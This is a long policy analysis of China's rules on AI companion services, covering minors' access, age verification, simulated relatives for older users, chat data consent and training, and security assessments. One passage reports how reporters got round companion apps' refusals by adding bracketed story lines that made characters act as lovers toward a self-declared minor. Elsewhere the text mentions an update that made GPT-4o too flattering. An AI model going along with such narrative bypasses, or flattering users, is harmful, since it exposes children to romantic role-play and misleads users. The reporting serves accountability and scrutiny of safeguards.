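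In practice the brother may get less than the law allows. Xingye requires a guardian's name, ID number and phone number before any minor can use its minor mode, so he would have to involve his parents after all. Just Security reports that only four personas remain in Maoxiang's minor mode: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. It cites a test by Beijing Daily, which found in July that even these didn't work. They appeared on the home page, but opening a chat produced a message saying the feature was unavailable in minor mode.

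This is a safe way for a company to comply, since a physics teacher character is unlikely to become a romantic companion. It also gives teenagers a strong reason to pose as adults, because those who lied about their age kept their companions. One young user told Beijing Daily that after they chose "under 18", the characters they had talked to for a long time disappeared from their profile, and that the choice couldn't be reversed.

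### A teenager's privacy and a parent's control

Geopolitechs pointed out that the draft clashed with the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires a guardian's consent only for the data of children under 14, so a 16-year-old can consent to the processing of their own data. The draft would have required the guardian's consent as well before a company passed on data collected in minor mode. Geopolitechs also asked what a provider should do if a parent wanted chats deleted and a 15-year-old firmly objected, and how the rules would respect teenagers as people with their own rights.

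The final measures give teenagers more independence than the draft did, moving the age threshold for parental consent to 14 and dropping parents' power over chat records. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Chinese think tank Pangoal Institution, told The Beijing News that the age threshold protects younger children while respecting older ones' right to develop through digital technology.

Parents can still see a "summary" of their child's use of the service, but the measures don't define the term. A daily total, such as 90 minutes, is useful to a parent and reveals little about the child. A list of characters could reveal that a boy has been talking to one designed for gay teenagers, or to one that helps people whose parents are divorcing. In some families, that disclosure can be dangerous.

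The argument for parental control is that children often hide heavy use, but some hide it because their parents would stop them, which is an argument against strong control. A sensible summary for the parent of a 16-year-old would give the time and money spent and any serious safety alert, and the app would show the teenager exactly what the parent sees. A parent of a nine-year-old could reasonably see more. 方, 吴 and 杨 (2026), researchers at Beijing Normal University, argue for this kind of change to minor mode in general, with children gaining more powers in stages as they get older.

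### What reporters found when they tested the apps

In April and May 2026, before the measures took effect, Southern Metropolis Daily tested companion apps including EchoMe, Zhumengdao and Miaowu. Users could skip youth mode with one tap. When a reporter mentioned being in middle school, a character replied that it was never too early to start a relationship. EchoMe and Zhumengdao later announced or introduced identity checks for users who say they are adults.

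On 14 July, the day before the ban began, the newspaper published tests of ten apps. All ten had a minor mode, but only two verified age in any way. Most of the others needed only a phone number and a code, and one let people chat without an account.

The results inside minor mode were more worrying because the app had already identified the user as a child. None of the ten apps fully blocked intimate role-play. PinkTalk offered 11 characters that users could date. A Maoxiang character agreed to be the reporter's father and told the reporter to confide only in him from then on.

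Several apps refused a direct request for a boyfriend. The reporter got round this by typing a line of story in brackets that said time had passed and the two had fallen for each other. The characters treated this as fact and behaved as lovers. The reporter had earlier claimed to be a minor, but none of the apps stopped the story for that reason. The filters apparently checked each request separately. A better filter would check what role the character is playing now, however the conversation got there.

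Apps were also more willing to play a brother or sister than a parent. Five accepted the sibling role at once, even though a sibling is also a relative. None of this broke the measures on the day of the test, but the companies had known the text for three months.

Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reported that several apps began requiring ID checks after the measures took effect. But when The Beijing News tested eight companion apps in August, it found that only two required users to verify their identity before entering adult mode, and neither scanned the user's face. On the other six, users could enter by dismissing the minor-mode notice. On one app, the lowest age a user could select was 18.

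The newspaper also interviewed Zhou Qi, a pupil in her last year of middle school who had used one companion app for two years and nine months. She had four accounts, including three adult accounts registered with the ID numbers of her father, mother and sister. The app suggested stories about friendship on her account for minors and mostly romance on the adult ones. She chatted for two or three hours a day in term time and at least five in the holidays, and she had spent nearly 300 yuan on monthly passes. She admitted she was emotionally dependent on the characters. Her parents didn't know about any of this, and she said they would stop her if they did.

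A time limit on the minor account was useless in her case because she could switch to another account. The company could say that it had checked three genuine ID numbers, and the measures don't specify whether that is enough. But the check only showed that the numbers belonged to adults, not that an adult was using the phone. If she used all four accounts on one device, the company also had a simple warning sign that it could have followed up without reading her chats.

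Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, suggested to Beijing Daily that apps ask users who are active mainly after school and during school holidays to confirm their age. If doubts remain, the app could ask for occasional face scans. This seems better than scanning everyone, since it would collect biometric data from fewer adults. It would identify Zhou Qi, whose family didn't know what she was doing, but not a child whose parent is willing to take the face scan for them.

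On 7 September, Fujian province's consumer council warned that some platforms weren't properly applying the ban and that minors could easily reach paid companion services, Quanzhou's news site reported. The council didn't say how many platforms it had checked. In November, Sichuan province approved rules for its capital, Chengdu, that repeat the ban and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to China News Service. The rules also tell parents to use minor mode and schools to teach children about the internet, but the agency's report mentions no new way of checking age.

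### How many children does this concern?

In the China Youth and Children Research Center's 2025 survey, over 60 percent of minors had used AI, and over 20 percent only wanted to chat with AI when something was troubling them. 科技前线站's *AI情感聊天正渗透超六成未成年人，家长如何守住孩子与AI的“安全边界”？* (2026) adds that the survey covered 8,563 primary and secondary pupils in seven provinces and cities, and that nearly 20 percent used AI often.

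The 60 percent figure includes children who have asked a chatbot even a single question about fractions, so the article's headline is wrong to say that emotional AI chat has reached over 60 percent of minors. Neither Xinhua nor Just Security gives the wording of the questions, so it is unclear whether pupils could choose more than one answer. If they could, a pupil might have chosen "only AI" for some worries and "my mother" for others.

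It also isn't clear whether the 20 percent are a share of all the pupils, which would make them at least 1,700, or only of those who had used AI, which would make them nearer 1,000. Seven provinces also may not represent the whole country. The sixth national survey of minors' internet use, which 方 and colleagues cite, found that 25.3 percent interacted with AI or virtual assistants. The gap between 25 and 60 percent may only reflect the difference between regular use and ever having tried it, but it shows that the results depend heavily on what a survey asks.

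None of these figures measures how many children have a virtual partner or relative, the subject of the ban. A doctor at Beijing Anding Hospital, a psychiatric hospital, has described an explosive rise over the past year or two in children who can't stop chatting with AI. This account is more relevant to the problem, though a clinic sees only the worst cases.

### What the gaming limits achieved

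China has tried time limits for minors before, on a much larger scale. In November 2019 it restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned play at night. Zendle, Flick, Gordon-Petrovskaya and colleagues (2023, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared records of more than 7 billion hours of play in China from before and after the change. They found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. An account was about 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the limits began.

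The study can't show that the limits failed for children. Its records didn't include players' ages, so more play by adults could have hidden a fall in play among minors. It also covered only games built with one company's software, and only the first months of the rule. But the data do include children who played on a parent's account, whom official figures on minors' accounts leave out.

In 2021 the government cut minors' gaming allowance to one hour, from 20:00 to 21:00, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. A year later, a report from China's games industry association found that more than 75 percent of minors played for less than three hours a week, and concluded that gaming addiction among minors was basically solved. The industry had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Some children probably did play less, since the limit was severe and companies enforced it more strictly, but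 a survey can easily miss children who play under a grandparent's name and don't want to admit it.

The same mistake could happen with companion apps. Under Article 23, providers report their users' ages and time spent on the service. Zhou Qi would appear in such a report as four separate users, one minor who kept to her limit and three adults who chatted a great deal.

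## Older users and the dropped ban on simulated relatives

The draft would have allowed a 15-year-old to have a virtual aunt with a guardian's consent, but it would have barred providers from offering a 70-year-old an AI version of her sister. The final measures ban virtual relatives for everyone under 18 and no longer mention them for older users.

| Subject | The draft | The final measures |
|---|---|---|
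| Emergency contact | Collected at registration (Article 11); the provider also guides older users to set one (Article 13) | No special rule for older users |
| Danger to life, health or property | Promptly notify the contact; offer psychological or emergency help (Article 13) | No special rule for older users |
| Simulated relatives and others close to the user | Banned (Article 13) | Not mentioned |
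| Guidance and warnings | No special rule | Guidance on healthy use and prominent risk warnings (Article 15) |
| Questions and requests for help | No special rule | Prompt action in response (Article 15) |

Neither article gives an age. China's law on the rights of older people applies from 60, so the ban would presumably have started there.

The draft's duty to notify an older user's contact added the most protection where money was at risk, because a threat to a younger adult's savings wouldn't have required a call to the family. The final measures require that call for users of every age, but only for major losses.

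The final measures weakened a health protection for older users. Suppose a man of 75 tells his AI companion that his left arm has gone numb. The draft would have required the provider to notify his emergency contact. The final Article 13 requires this only for major losses and for extreme situations such as a stated intention to commit suicide, so the provider probably wouldn't have to notify anyone in this case. The provider must still respond to the safety risk, and Article 15 requires prompt action if he asks for help.

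### How far the ban would have reached

The draft banned services that simulate an older user's "relatives" or 特定关系人, a term it didn't define. Geopolitechs translates the term as people with "specific relationships" to the user. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), uses "specific acquaintances". Under that translation, the ban might have covered an old colleague or a neighbour.

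The draft also left unclear whether the ban covered invented relatives. Its wording most naturally refers to real people in the user's life, living or dead, so a robot "grandson" not modeled on a real person might have been legal. But an official worried about lonely people treating a machine as family could have read the ban more broadly.

The ban had no exception for consent, so a daughter working in another city could not have let her father's AI companion use her voice, even if both of them wanted it.

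### What Article 15 asks for instead

The replacement is much vaguer, and a provider could argue that a help page and a warning at sign-up satisfy most of it. Han Kun describes the treatment of older users as encouragement plus constraint, and says the measures strictly forbid using human-like features to lure them, but Article 15 contains no such ban. Article 8's bans on manipulation and over-catering apply, but they aren't specific to older users.

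"Prominent" should mean something different for older users. 杨 describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, whose daughter wrote the steps for using an AI assistant in large print and stuck the note to the back of her phone. A pop-up in small type would be little use to her. It would be much better to tell her aloud that the voice is a computer and that she should ring her daughter before sending anyone money.

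Providers have some reason to take this seriously, because Article 23 requires their security assessments to cover protections for older users. The draft's list of assessment topics didn't specifically mention older users.

### Why the ban disappeared

Officials don't appear to have given a reason for dropping the ban. The CAC official quoted in Legal Affairs Reference described the aims of the final measures only in general terms, such as sound development and regulated use. In commentary on the draft, as summarised by Geopolitechs, Li Qiangzhi didn't explain the original reason for the ban.

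The explanations for dropping the ban come from commentators. Geopolitechs counts the ban, like human takeover, among the rigid requirements that the CAC relaxed out of pragmatism. Pragmatism explains the change to human takeover better than the dropped ban, because refusing to build a replica of a user's son costs a company almost nothing. The company would still have to know the user's age and notice when a custom persona was based on a relative.

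There are at least two other plausible reasons. The CAC may have decided that the ban was unfair to competent adults, or it may have wanted to cover replicas of real people in its separate rules on digital virtual humans, which it published in draft a week before the final measures. The timing fits the second reason but doesn't show what the drafters were thinking.

### Fraud, confusion and grief

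Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, warned in Yicai in August 2026 that criminals could use virtual humans to defraud older people in a new and well-hidden way. This danger is real, but a ban on companion services would do little to prevent it, because a criminal who clones a son's voice to ask for bail money would ignore requirements such as filing a security assessment. The ban would have been more useful against a lawful company whose simulated son kept recommending health supplements, though Article 8 may already cover that as manipulation.

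The risk of confusion is a better argument for the ban. Han Kun points out that a recognisable face and voice can make users feel they are dealing with a particular person, such as a celebrity or a dead relative, which increases the risk of dependence. Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University whom 杨 cites, thinks older adults and children are more prone to attachment because AI is always available, patient and compliant. A woman with dementia may forget within minutes a notice that the voice is AI, and a replica of her dead husband could then leave her waiting for him to come home.

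But most people in their sixties don't have dementia, and age is a poor way to identify those who do. 董 and 汪 criticise the final measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. If their proposal to consider mental condition were applied to simulated relatives, it could protect a severely depressed widower of 45 and let a healthy woman of 70 decide for herself.

Grief also makes people easy to exploit. In *Who Owns the Dead?*, Pacheco da Silva describes an unregulated market in digital replicas that "treats death as a business opportunity". A company that charges a widow by the month to talk to a replica of her husband can raise the price, because no competitor offers the same replica and she would lose him again if she stopped paying. This is the strongest argument for the ban, but it applies to bereaved people of any age. The draft's ban would not have protected the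 woman who rebuilt her dead boyfriend as a custom persona unless she was old enough.

### Comfort and choice

Chinese scholars who study "AI resurrection" acknowledge that it can comfort the bereaved. Hong Changhui and Ruan Shiwen (2025) accept that a replica can answer a deep longing for someone who has died. They object that it reproduces the person's voice and face without their inner character, and that it neglects the rights of the dead. Huang Jinquan, a philosopher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, writes that the technology meets needs such as emotional connection and preserving memories. Huang worries about dependence, privacy and dignity, but proposes principles for responsible use rather than a ban.

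Cui Jingzi's argument in 法治日报 is about users in general, but it applies well to older people. Cui accepts that human-like services can meet legitimate emotional needs, and thinks the law should target manipulation. Cui also wants fuller disclosure and separate settings for the features that most affect emotional attachment. A widow could then let a replica of her husband retell family stories, but stop it from saying it loves her or messaging her first.

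This is more respectful than a flat ban. A 65-year-old may still be running a company or sitting on a university committee, and it is odd to let her manage other people's money but not talk to a simulation of her brother. But Article 15 doesn't require any of Cui's safeguards. A narrower rule could have removed much of the danger while still allowing people this comfort, for example by requiring consent from any living person being simulated and forbidding simulated relatives to bring up money.

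For now the choice is partly theoretical, because the largest platforms withdrew their custom personas in July, including those modelled on dead relatives.

### Promoting companionship for an ageing population

Both texts encourage companionship services for older people. Article 6 of the draft did so on the condition that providers first fully demonstrate that the service is safe and reliable. The final Article 6 drops that condition and states only that they should expand "in an orderly manner".

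The draft took a coherent position by promoting AI companions for older people while banning those that simulate relatives. The final measures dropped that ban and left the choice of role to the market. This may matter because an obvious way to make a companion appeal to a lonely parent is to give it the voice of their son or daughter.

Older people are a large potential market for AI companions. According to Just Security, China has 323 million people aged 60 and over, or 23 percent of the population. More than half of them, over 160 million, are "empty-nesters", whose children don't live with them, although many live with a spouse and aren't necessarily lonely. Few older people seem to be customers yet. Just Security also cites a market forecast in which users aged 18 to 24 make up about 65 percent of the companion market.

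Chen Xiulan has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She likes that it doesn't get impatient when she forgets an answer and asks again. She mostly asks about the weather, her diet and her medicines, so the speaker may count as a question-answering tool outside the measures. It also comforts her without pretending to be a relative.

The evidence that companion AI reduces loneliness in old age is much weaker than the enthusiasm for it suggests. Just Security mentions research in which even brief chatbot exchanges eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults, but it gives no figures for the size or duration of the effect. Feeling better after a short chat also doesn't show that someone will be less lonely a year later. The Finnish study of long-term chatbot use wasn't specific to older people.

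A useful trial would need only about 525 people over 60 who live alone. Researchers could randomly assign 175 each to an AI companion with an invented character, a companion with a consenting relative's voice, or a weekly call from a volunteer. That would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in loneliness between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level. They should also count visits and calls from real relatives. Chinese law requires adult children who live apart from their parents to visit or greet them often, and a son might do so less if an AI companion spoke to his mother in his voice.

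### The draft rules on digital virtual humans

The CAC published its draft rules on digital virtual humans on 3 April 2026. According to Han Kun, the measures on human-like services govern how far an AI may act like a person, while the virtual human draft covers whose identity it uses and whether users will take it for someone in particular. The dropped ban was largely about identity.

Under the virtual human draft, a company would need a person's separate consent before using sensitive personal information, such as a face, to build a virtual human. If the person withdrew consent, the company would have to deregister the virtual human. The draft would also ban defacing or degrading someone's likeness and require a prominent "digital human" label throughout. GDN Online reports that the draft would ban virtual intimate relationships for under-18s, as the final measures already do.

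Dead people can't give or withdraw consent. Han Kun says the draft includes rules on using their personality interests, which are legally protected interests in things like name and likeness. The Civil Code already lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents take action against anyone who infringes these interests. But it doesn't rank these relatives, so it doesn't clearly settle what happens if a widow wants a replica of her husband and their son objects.

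Many replicas may fall outside the draft. It defines a digital virtual human as a virtual image that simulates human appearance, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). A replica of a dead husband that communicates only by text or voice has no simulated appearance, though his widow could find it just as convincing.

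Where the draft does apply, it might require too much of her. Han Kun says that people who use these services would share duties such as content review and emergency response with the provider. Those duties make sense for a shop running a virtual salesperson. The CTILS analysis suggests lighter duties for individuals working on personal creative projects, and a private replica of a relative seems to deserve at least as much leniency.

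The consent rules mainly protect the person copied. If a daughter agrees to a replica of herself and her confused father mistakes it for her, her consent doesn't help him, and he has only the label and the general safeguards to rely on.

The comment period for the virtual human draft ended on 6 May. Chen Bing was still urging the government to bring the rules into force in August, and no final version appears to have followed. The main rules for a company that sells a 70-year-old a replica of her late husband are therefore Article 15, the general bans in Article 8 and the Civil Code.

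## Chat records, consent and model training

An AI companion needs to store what users tell it in order to remember them, and the company may also want to train its next model on those records. Article 16 of the final measures covers interaction data, meaning chat records and anything else the user and the service exchange. Article 11 covers training data, and Article 17 covers children's data.

| Subject | The draft | The final measures |
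|---|---|---|
| Security | Encryption, security audits and access control | Encryption and access control |
| Sharing with third parties | Express consent of the "rights holder", plus a guardian's separate consent for data from minor mode | Express consent of the "rights holder" |
| User's control over records | Delete | Copy and delete |
| Guardian's control over records | May ask for deletion of a minor's records | Not mentioned |
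| Training on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data and sensitive personal information | Separate consent only for interaction data that is the user's sensitive personal information |
| Audit of minors' data | Every year | No frequency given |

### Collecting and securing a message

The Personal Information Protection Law requires a provider to have a legitimate purpose for collecting data and to collect only the minimum needed for it. Zhang Li told 法治日报 that a company can't treat the purchase or activation of a robot as general, permanent and irrevocable consent. Zhang also wants companion robots to process data on the device where possible and to show clearly when the camera or microphone is on, neither of which Article 16 requires.

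Encryption protects chats from a thief who copies the database or intercepts the connection. It doesn't hide them from the provider, because the model running on the provider's servers needs the unencrypted text of a message to answer it. Article 13 also calls for the provider to notice when a user is in danger.

Access control, which determines who inside the company can open a chat, therefore matters at least as much. The draft also required security audits, but the final Article 16 doesn't mention them. Zhang still recommends auditing access logs, which seems wise because a company could otherwise easily miss an engineer reading an ex-girlfriend's conversations.

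### Sharing chats with other companies

Both texts forbid providers from giving interaction data to third parties unless the law allows it or the "rights holder" (权利人) expressly consents. Neither defines the rights holder. Latham & Watkins takes it to be the user, which is the sensible reading, but the final text also requires providers to implement "data property rights", which companies can hold too. Zhang calls the phrase "data belongs to the user" a statement of values rather than an accurate description of the law. In Zhang's view, users control their personal information, but no single user owns all of a company's lawfully developed model parameters or properly anonymised data.

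A provider still couldn't plausibly name itself the rights holder and consent on its own behalf, since the ban would then mean nothing.

An advertiser is clearly a third party, but a model supplier that receives each message from a companion app and sends back a reply may not be. The Personal Information Protection Law distinguishes a contractor, which processes data on a company's instructions, from a recipient that decides for itself how to use the data. Only transfers to that kind of recipient require the user's separate consent. A supplier that just generates replies would normally be a contractor, but one that kept the chats to improve its own model would be using them for its own purposes.

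The National Data Administration, which oversees China's data policy, took a similar approach in draft opinions on data for AI that Xinhua reported in November 2026. Under the text published by Jiemian News, a contractor would need its client's express authorisation to train on the client's data, and could not infringe anyone else's rights. A companion app's authorisation therefore wouldn't allow its model supplier to infringe users' rights. The opinions are open for comment until 6 December and are not yet in force.

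The draft's extra consent rule for minor mode applied to everyone under 18, which 贾 and 龙 saw as special protection for minors. The final measures dropped the rule, so a 15-year-old can agree to share their chat records without a parent's consent. This is harder to defend than letting the same teenager sign up for an AI friend, because a teenager can judge whether they enjoy the conversation but probably not what another company might do with the records in ten years.

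### Why the draft's training rule alarmed developers

The draft would have required providers to get users' separate consent to train on any interaction data, replacing the usual opt-out. Geopolitechs reported that nearly all Chinese consumer AI products trained on users' data by default, and expected the rule to make the data "almost impossible to obtain".

Developers want chat records because good training text is scarce and users' reactions show where a model fails. Companies that make AI companions probably need these records even more than other developers do, because the public internet contains few examples of one person talking affectionately to the same character for months.

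"Almost impossible" is probably too strong, though. If 5 percent of users agreed, an app with a million users would still have chats from 50,000 people. A start-up with 20,000 users would have chats from only 1,000, so the rule would have hurt small companies most. The people who agreed might also be unusually attached to their companions, which would make their conversations a poor guide to what other users want.

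Singer and Sheehan called this consent requirement the most burdensome of the draft's operational requirements and a prime candidate for softening or removal. The final measures did soften it, and Article 16 requires separate consent only where the interaction data is the user's sensitive personal information.

Article 16 adds little to the Personal Information Protection Law, which already requires separate consent when a company relies on consent to process sensitive information. Its main benefit is that it treats training as a separate use. A woman who agrees to discuss her depression with an AI companion hasn't thereby agreed to let the company train its next model on what she wrote.

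The measures on human-like services no longer require a provider to ask separately about training on other chats, so it can again train on them by default and offer an opt-out. The 2023 generative AI measures still require consent or another legal ground for training on personal information.

The final text also leaves properly anonymised chats outside the training ban. In the Chinese text of the draft, the ban covered interaction data as well as sensitive personal information, so read literally it included chats that no longer identified anyone. Chats legally count as anonymised only if nobody can identify the person or restore the original data. Deleting a teacher's name isn't enough if the chat still mentions a rare illness, a village school and a recent divorce.

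Some lawyers still want more than Article 16 requires. Zhang thinks companies should give a separate, prominent notice and get consent whenever they use personal data for training. Wang Fei, a lawyer at the Jingdu firm, prefers a separate permission for each type of use. Both proposals are close to the draft's rule.

### Five messages under both texts

The Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive personal information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, personal safety or property. Its examples include health, financial accounts, biometric data, religious belief, and all personal information about children under 14. The table applies that definition to five messages a companion app might receive, all written by adults except the last.

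| Message | Classification | Training under the draft | Training under the final measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good morning!" | Ordinary personal information when linked to an account | Separate consent | No separate consent |
| "The doctor says I have bipolar disorder." | Sensitive (health) | Separate consent | Separate consent |
| "My salary goes into this account", followed by the number | Sensitive (financial account) | Separate consent | Separate consent |
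| "My boyfriend and I had a row about moving house." | Usually ordinary | Separate consent | Usually no separate consent |
| "Help me name my hamster", from a 13-year-old | Sensitive (age) | Guardian's separate consent | Guardian's separate consent |

Few people would mind a model learning from the greeting "good morning", which is why the draft seemed excessive. The hamster message is just as harmless, but the child's age makes it sensitive. The provider can apply this rule only if it knows the child's age, so messages from a 13-year-old with an adult account could easily end up in the training data.

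The sensitive part of the bank message is the account number. A user who writes "I'm broke until Friday" has probably revealed nothing that the law treats as sensitive.

The quarrel is the most important case. It doesn't fit any of the listed categories, although it could become sensitive if the user mentioned violence or revealed her sexual orientation. Developers have little use for account numbers but a strong interest in how people talk when they are hurt and which replies keep them talking. Cui Jingzi argued in 法治日报 that respect for human dignity rules out treating users as a data resource. If that is right, the final text leaves a large gap, because much of what people tell an AI companion is intimate but not clearly sensitive in the legal sense.

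The CAC could have closed this gap while burdening the industry less than the draft's critics feared. Once Article 2 limited the measures to continuous emotional interaction, the stricter rule would have applied mainly to companion products.

Article 16 also covers only the *user's* sensitive information. If the woman in the example wrote that her boyfriend had HIV, Article 16 wouldn't cover the diagnosis, because it is his information. The Personal Information Protection Law still protects him, but the provider has no practical way to ask for his consent, so it should keep the message out of training.

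Sensitive messages are hard to identify. "It came back positive" is health information only if the previous message mentioned a test. The companion's reply may repeat the diagnosis, so removing only the user's message isn't enough. If an app handled 10 million messages a day, 2 percent of them sensitive, even a filter that caught 95 percent of those would miss 10,000 a day. It would be safer to discard the whole conversation whenever the filter flags one message.

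When a provider asks for consent, it should do so outside the role-play. If a virtual boyfriend asks "Will you let me learn from us?", refusing may feel like rejecting him. The law requires consent to be voluntary and informed, and a plain settings page is much more likely to meet that standard.

### Copying and deleting records

The draft gave users a right to delete their interaction data, and the final measures add a right to copy it. The Personal Information Protection Law already gave people a general right to copy their data, but Article 16 now requires the provider to offer the option in the service. This is useful to someone whose companion is about to shut down, or who needs evidence that a character pressured them into spending money. The measures don't specify a file format. A copy of the chats won't recreate the companion in another app, because its personality also depends on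 the provider's model and instructions.

Many AI companions keep notes about the user, such as "had a miscarriage in March", separately from the chat history. If the user deletes the conversation but the app keeps the note, her companion may bring up the miscarriage again. Article 16 gives chat records as an example of interaction data and doesn't mention such notes. The notes are still personal information, so a provider should delete them along with the chat or let the user delete them separately. Article 10 requires providers to keep network logs, so some record that she used the service will remain for a time even after the chat and notes are gone.

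The final measures omit the draft's provision that guardians could ask a provider to delete a minor's chats, but parents may still have this power. China's regulations on protecting minors online, in force since January 2024, require companies to provide convenient ways for minors or their guardians to delete a minor's personal information when they lawfully ask. A parent's request should normally succeed for a child under 14, since a guardian must already consent to the processing of that child's data. The law is much less clear when a 16-year-old objects to the deletion.

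### Does deleting a chat change the model?

Deleting a chat message usually doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. During training, each example slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model doesn't keep the message as a separate record that the company can find and erase, so deleting the message from the company's database leaves the parameters unchanged.

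Models sometimes memorise text they are trained on, although most single messages have a tiny effect and can't be recovered. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce word for word hundreds of passages from its training data. Some included names and phone numbers, even when they had appeared in only one document. A companion model that memorised a chat could in principle repeat part of it to a stranger.

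The surest way to remove a deleted chat's influence is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every deletion is impractical with a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one person's data, the developer then retrains only the model that used it. This is hard to apply to large language models, which developers normally train on all the data together. Other methods try to suppress particular information in a trained model, but it is difficult to prove that the information is gone.

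The measures don't address what happens to a trained model when a user withdraws consent. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, withdrawing consent doesn't invalidate earlier processing, so a model that was trained lawfully doesn't become unlawful when a user later changes her mind. The law also requires the company to stop all processing except storage and security measures if deletion is technically hard. If a model's parameters counted as the user's personal information, the company might have to take the model out of service. That would be drastic, and it makes more sense to apply the rule only when the model can reproduce her information.

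The National Data Administration's draft opinions would also let a company keep its rights in a model after discovering that some of its training data broke the rules, provided that the company accepted its legal liability and keeping those rights didn't itself break the law. This would keep a company from losing an expensive model over one bad record. But it would also give companies less reason to check consent before training, especially if the penalty were small compared with the model's value.

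Providers could avoid much of the difficulty by holding new chats for a period, such as 30 days, before adding them to a training set. Users could then delete chats they regretted before a model was trained on them. If users deleted chats later, the provider could still remove them from the set before training its next model. Neither step would change an existing model, but both would take little effort.

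A user who suspects that a company trained on her chats without permission will struggle to prove it. Zhang points out that under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that infringes someone's rights is presumed to be at fault unless it shows otherwise. This presumption helps her only after she has evidence that the company used her data and harmed her.

### What training data must contain

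Providers need consent to use chats to train models. Article 11 adds rules on the quality and content of all training data, including books, web pages and artificial conversations.

| Subject | The draft, Article 10 | The final measures, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Lawful and traceable | Lawful |
| Values | Consistent with core socialist values and reflecting "excellent traditional Chinese culture" | Consistent with the requirements of core socialist values |
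| Cleaning and labelling | Required | Required, following national rules |
| Variety and safety | More diverse data, negative sampling and adversarial training | The same |
| Synthetic data | Assess its safety | The same |
| Upkeep | Routine checks and regular updates | The same |

The core socialist values are an official list of twelve, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Geopolitechs thought the draft's wording on values and culture would be very hard to turn into practical compliance steps. The cultural requirement was especially awkward because conversations about insomnia, for example, could be excellent training data without reflecting traditional culture. The CAC dropped the cultural requirement but kept the one on values.

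Companies have some experience with the remaining requirement. As Singer and Sheehan explain, the 2023 generative AI measures also required providers to uphold core socialist values without specifying how to test for compliance. Several months later, the standards committee TC260 published a document on checking training data and model outputs for illegal content. Providers of companion AI can reuse those checks, but a filter for banned political content won't detect conversations that train a character to make users feel guilty.

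Negative sampling and adversarial training are more useful against that problem. In negative sampling, developers include examples of bad behaviour, such as a character threatening to hurt itself if the user leaves, so that the model learns to avoid it. In adversarial training, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model on better responses to the same attacks. Article 11 lists both methods as ways to make a model's output safer, but it doesn't specify which behaviours to test or how often the model may fail.

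Synthetic data (text generated by a model) could reduce a company's need for users' chats. A developer might generate 100,000 artificial quarrels instead of collecting real ones. But if the model writing them tends to flatter people, a companion trained on them will learn to do the same. If the developer instead asks a model to rewrite real chats, the new version may still include a user's medical diagnosis. A useful safety assessment would therefore look for both bad behaviour and details about real people.

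The removal of the word "traceable" is more serious than the removal of the reference to traditional culture. A company that can't tell where a training example came from can't easily remove a user's chats from the next training set or show that the user consented. The National Data Administration's draft opinions encourage keeping records of data sources, authorisations and processing, which would help, but they do not require it.

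### Audits of minors' data

Article 17 requires providers to audit whether their handling of minors' personal information complies with the law. They may do this themselves or hire a professional body. The draft required yearly audits, but the final text refers only to "relevant state provisions".

The change makes little practical difference, because the regulations on protecting minors online already require a yearly audit and a report to the authorities. Those regulations rank above the measures and cover everyone under 18. The draft also required provincial CAC offices to review the audit results each year. The final text keeps the annual review but does not mention audits in it.

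Neither version specifies what an audit must examine. A company could check that its privacy policy was correct without checking whether any child's chats were in a training set. A better audit would follow a sample of minors' accounts from registration through data storage, sharing and training, then check whether deleted chats remained in the company's memory notes or backups.

The audit would also need to look for minors registered as adults, such as Zhou Qi, the pupil who used her relatives' ID numbers. An audit limited to registered minors would miss most of her romantic conversations, and the company could be training on them by default.

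## Security assessments, filings and penalties

Providers audit their own handling of children's data, and they also assess their own safety. Article 22 of the final measures requires a provider to carry out a security assessment in any of these cases:

- It launches a human-like interactive service or adds related functions.
- New technology causes a major change in the service.
- The service has more than one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
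- The service has security risks that may affect national security or the public interest.
- A CAC office at provincial level or above orders an assessment, or national authorities require one in some other situation.

The provider sends its report to the CAC office in its province, which shares the information with other departments. The office does a paper review of the reports each year. If it finds that a provider skipped an assessment, it must order the provider to complete one by a deadline, and it can inspect the provider's premises if it thinks this necessary.

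The measures don't require the provincial office to approve a service before launch. They also don't state clearly whether the report must come before launch. Latham & Watkins reads the article as requiring an assessment before launch, which is the safer assumption.

| Subject | The draft | The final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that trigger an assessment | Possible harm to national security, the public interest or anyone's lawful rights; missing safeguards | Risks that may affect national security, the public interest "or the like" |
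| Order to one provider | Not mentioned | A CAC office at provincial level or above can order an assessment |
| On-site check | Inspection and audit | Inspection |
| Who can summon managers | Authorities at provincial level or above | No level specified |
| Strongest order | Suspend the service | Stop the service |
| Fines | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The user thresholds are clear, but the measures don't define a "major change". Replacing the underlying language model should normally count, since it can alter the personality of every companion in the app. Routine updates are harder to classify. For example, the engineers who released the update that made GPT-4o too flattering might not have considered it a major change.

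The assessment triggers also leave gaps for both small and large services. A small app that launched in 2024 could argue that it didn't "launch" after the measures took effect, because they contain no transitional rule for existing services. Once a service has passed both user thresholds, growth alone doesn't clearly trigger another assessment, even from one million users to 50 million.

### What the report must contain

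Article 23 lists seven subjects for security assessments: security safeguards, training data, the response to users in extreme situations, the number of users with their ages and usage time, protections for minors and older people, complaints, and the correction of major risks found earlier. It also includes a catch-all for anything else that needs assessing.

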